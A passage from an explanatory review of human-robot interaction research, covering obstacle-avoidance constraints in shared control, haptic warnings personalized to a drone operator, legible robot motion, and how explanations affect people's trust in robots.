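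If it does, a compromise setting would please neither group. But the people who preferred no assistance had not shown that they could do without obstacle avoidance. The version with the fewest collisions had the constraint and no suggestions, so a designer could keep the constraint for everyone and drop the suggestions for those who dislike them.

A robot can also enforce a hard limit and still leave the decision to the person. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) describes a filter that works on the person's goal instead of on each movement. When the robot can't safely reach the goal someone has chosen, it proposes a similar one that it can.

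### Warnings fitted to one operator

A warning leaves all the control with the person. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) presents a way to fit warnings to a drone operator's preferences. The operator steers with a haptic stylus, a pen-like controller that can push back against the hand. A barrier filter calculates the safe command closest to the operator's command, and the stylus pushes with a force proportional to the difference between the two. The drone receives only the operator's command, so it will fly into a wall if the operator steers it there.

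The operator's commands set the drone's acceleration, so the barrier condition includes a second derivative:

d²h/dt² + k₂ × dh/dt + k₁h ≥ 0

The gains k₁ and k₂ determine when the stylus starts to push and how hard. Few operators could choose them directly, so the method works them out from a replay:

1. The operator flies once with standard gains while the program records the flight.
2. The operator watches the replay and feels the forces again. At a few moments, they make the force stronger or weaker, but they can't change its direction.
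3. A Gaussian process fills in the rest of the flight. It assumes that the original force was right unless a nearby mark suggests otherwise. If the operator doubles the force at one moment and the time scale is 1 second, the force a second away is 1.61 times the original, and two seconds away it is 1.14 times. The operator can adjust the time scale.
4. The program looks for the gains that best reproduce these forces.

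Suppose the drone is flying at 2 m/s straight at a wall and is 2 metres outside the required clearance, so h is 2 and dh/dt is −2. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, the condition requires braking at 2 m/s². If the operator holds a steady speed, the stylus pushes back with 2 units of force. An operator who wants 3 units could get them by raising k₂ to 2.5 or by lowering k₁ to 0.5. A second mark at the same speed but 1 metre closer would distinguish the two, because raising k₂ gives 4 units there and lowering k₁ gives 3.5.

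An optimiser computes the force, so the program has to calculate how a small change in each gain would affect the result. It does this by differentiating the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the same equations that some methods use to learn constraints from demonstrations. In the wall example, raising k₂ by 0.1 adds 0.2 units of force, and raising k₁ by 0.1 removes 0.2. The program repeatedly adjusts the gains by small amounts to bring the forces closer to what the operator wants. It leaves out moments when the operator's command is already safe, because there is no force to learn from.

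The main test used 358 moments from one simulated flight. Learning a single pair of gains reduced the mean squared error in the force by 19.4 per cent, and learning separate pairs for the two most informative kinds of object reduced it by 23.1 per cent. More than three quarters of the error remained, partly because a few fixed gains can't reproduce the operator's moment-by-moment changes. Zhang and Tron measured the improvement on the same moments they used for learning, so it doesn't show how well the gains would work on another flight.

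The paper also demonstrates the method on a small real drone with three obstacles. The operator asked for a stronger push near the first, none near the second and a weaker one near the third, and the learned gains produced roughly that behavior. The paper doesn't state how many people used the system and leaves a user study to future work.

The method doesn't guarantee that the drone will avoid collisions. As the second obstacle shows, an operator who wrongly thinks an obstacle is harmless can switch off the only protection against it. A designer could avoid this by using the learned gains for the stylus and giving the drone a separate filter whose gains the operator can't change.

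### Changing the belief instead of the robot

The other option is to leave the robot's limits alone and give people a better idea of what it will do. One way is legible motion, which lets an observer quickly work out the robot's goal. It differs from predictable motion, which people expect when they already know the goal. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) describes an arm that picks one block from a grid. The predictable path is a straight line to the block. On the legible path, the arm first lines up with the block's column, which rules out the other columns early. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which legible motion improved perceived safety, comfort and trust.

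Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied people who met a robot head-on in a hallway. They model the pedestrian's belief that the robot will pass on the left as

P(left) = exp(−C_left/λ) / (exp(−C_left/λ) + exp(−C_right/λ))

where each C measures how badly the robot's motion so far fits that side, and λ rises with distraction. If the motion fits the left better by 1 point, an attentive pedestrian with a λ of 1 is 73 per cent sure of it, while a distracted one with a λ of 5 is only 55 per cent sure. A wider swerve that raises the difference to 3 points makes them 95 and 65 per cent sure.

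In one study of 45 people, a robot that signalled its passing side let people walk more smoothly than one that signalled its destination. People also rated it as more competent and less demanding. In a second study of 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, but their ratings didn't consistently improve. A robot that learned only from ratings could miss this benefit.

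Legible motion can also reduce needless interventions. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot whose motion shows its guess at the operator's goal. Operators who could see that the guess was correct handed over control sooner. Their effort fell by 47 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent with a physical robot.

The evidence for explanations is more mixed. In *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023), 26 people told a robot how they wanted it to get around obstacles, for example clockwise. A shield made the robot follow the preference only when the preferred action was safe and at least as good for the task as the robot's own choice. Explanations alone did not make the robot significantly more transparent than one that ignored preferences and explained nothing. People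 felt safest and most comfortable with a robot that both followed their preferences and explained itself. The explanations may have worked partly because the robot was already doing what people wanted.

The main objection to changing people's beliefs is that it can produce unfounded confidence. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a home healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to believe the robot and trusted it too much, whether it communicated with low or high transparency. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) warns that explanations generated by language models may contain invented details or fail to reflect the robot's actual reasoning.

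Legible motion is harder to fake because the robot has to start doing what it signals. But it shows what a robot intends, not what it can do. If the robot in the braking example steers early to one side, both observers will relax, but the trusting one will still believe the robot can stop within half a metre.

A more useful signal would show the robot's stopping distance, perhaps as a line of light on the floor 1 metre ahead of it. The cautious observer could then relax at 1.5 metres, and the trusting observer would learn to step back before the line reached them. On a questionnaire about how safe people feel, the cautious observer's change would look like an improvement and the trusting observer's like a failure.
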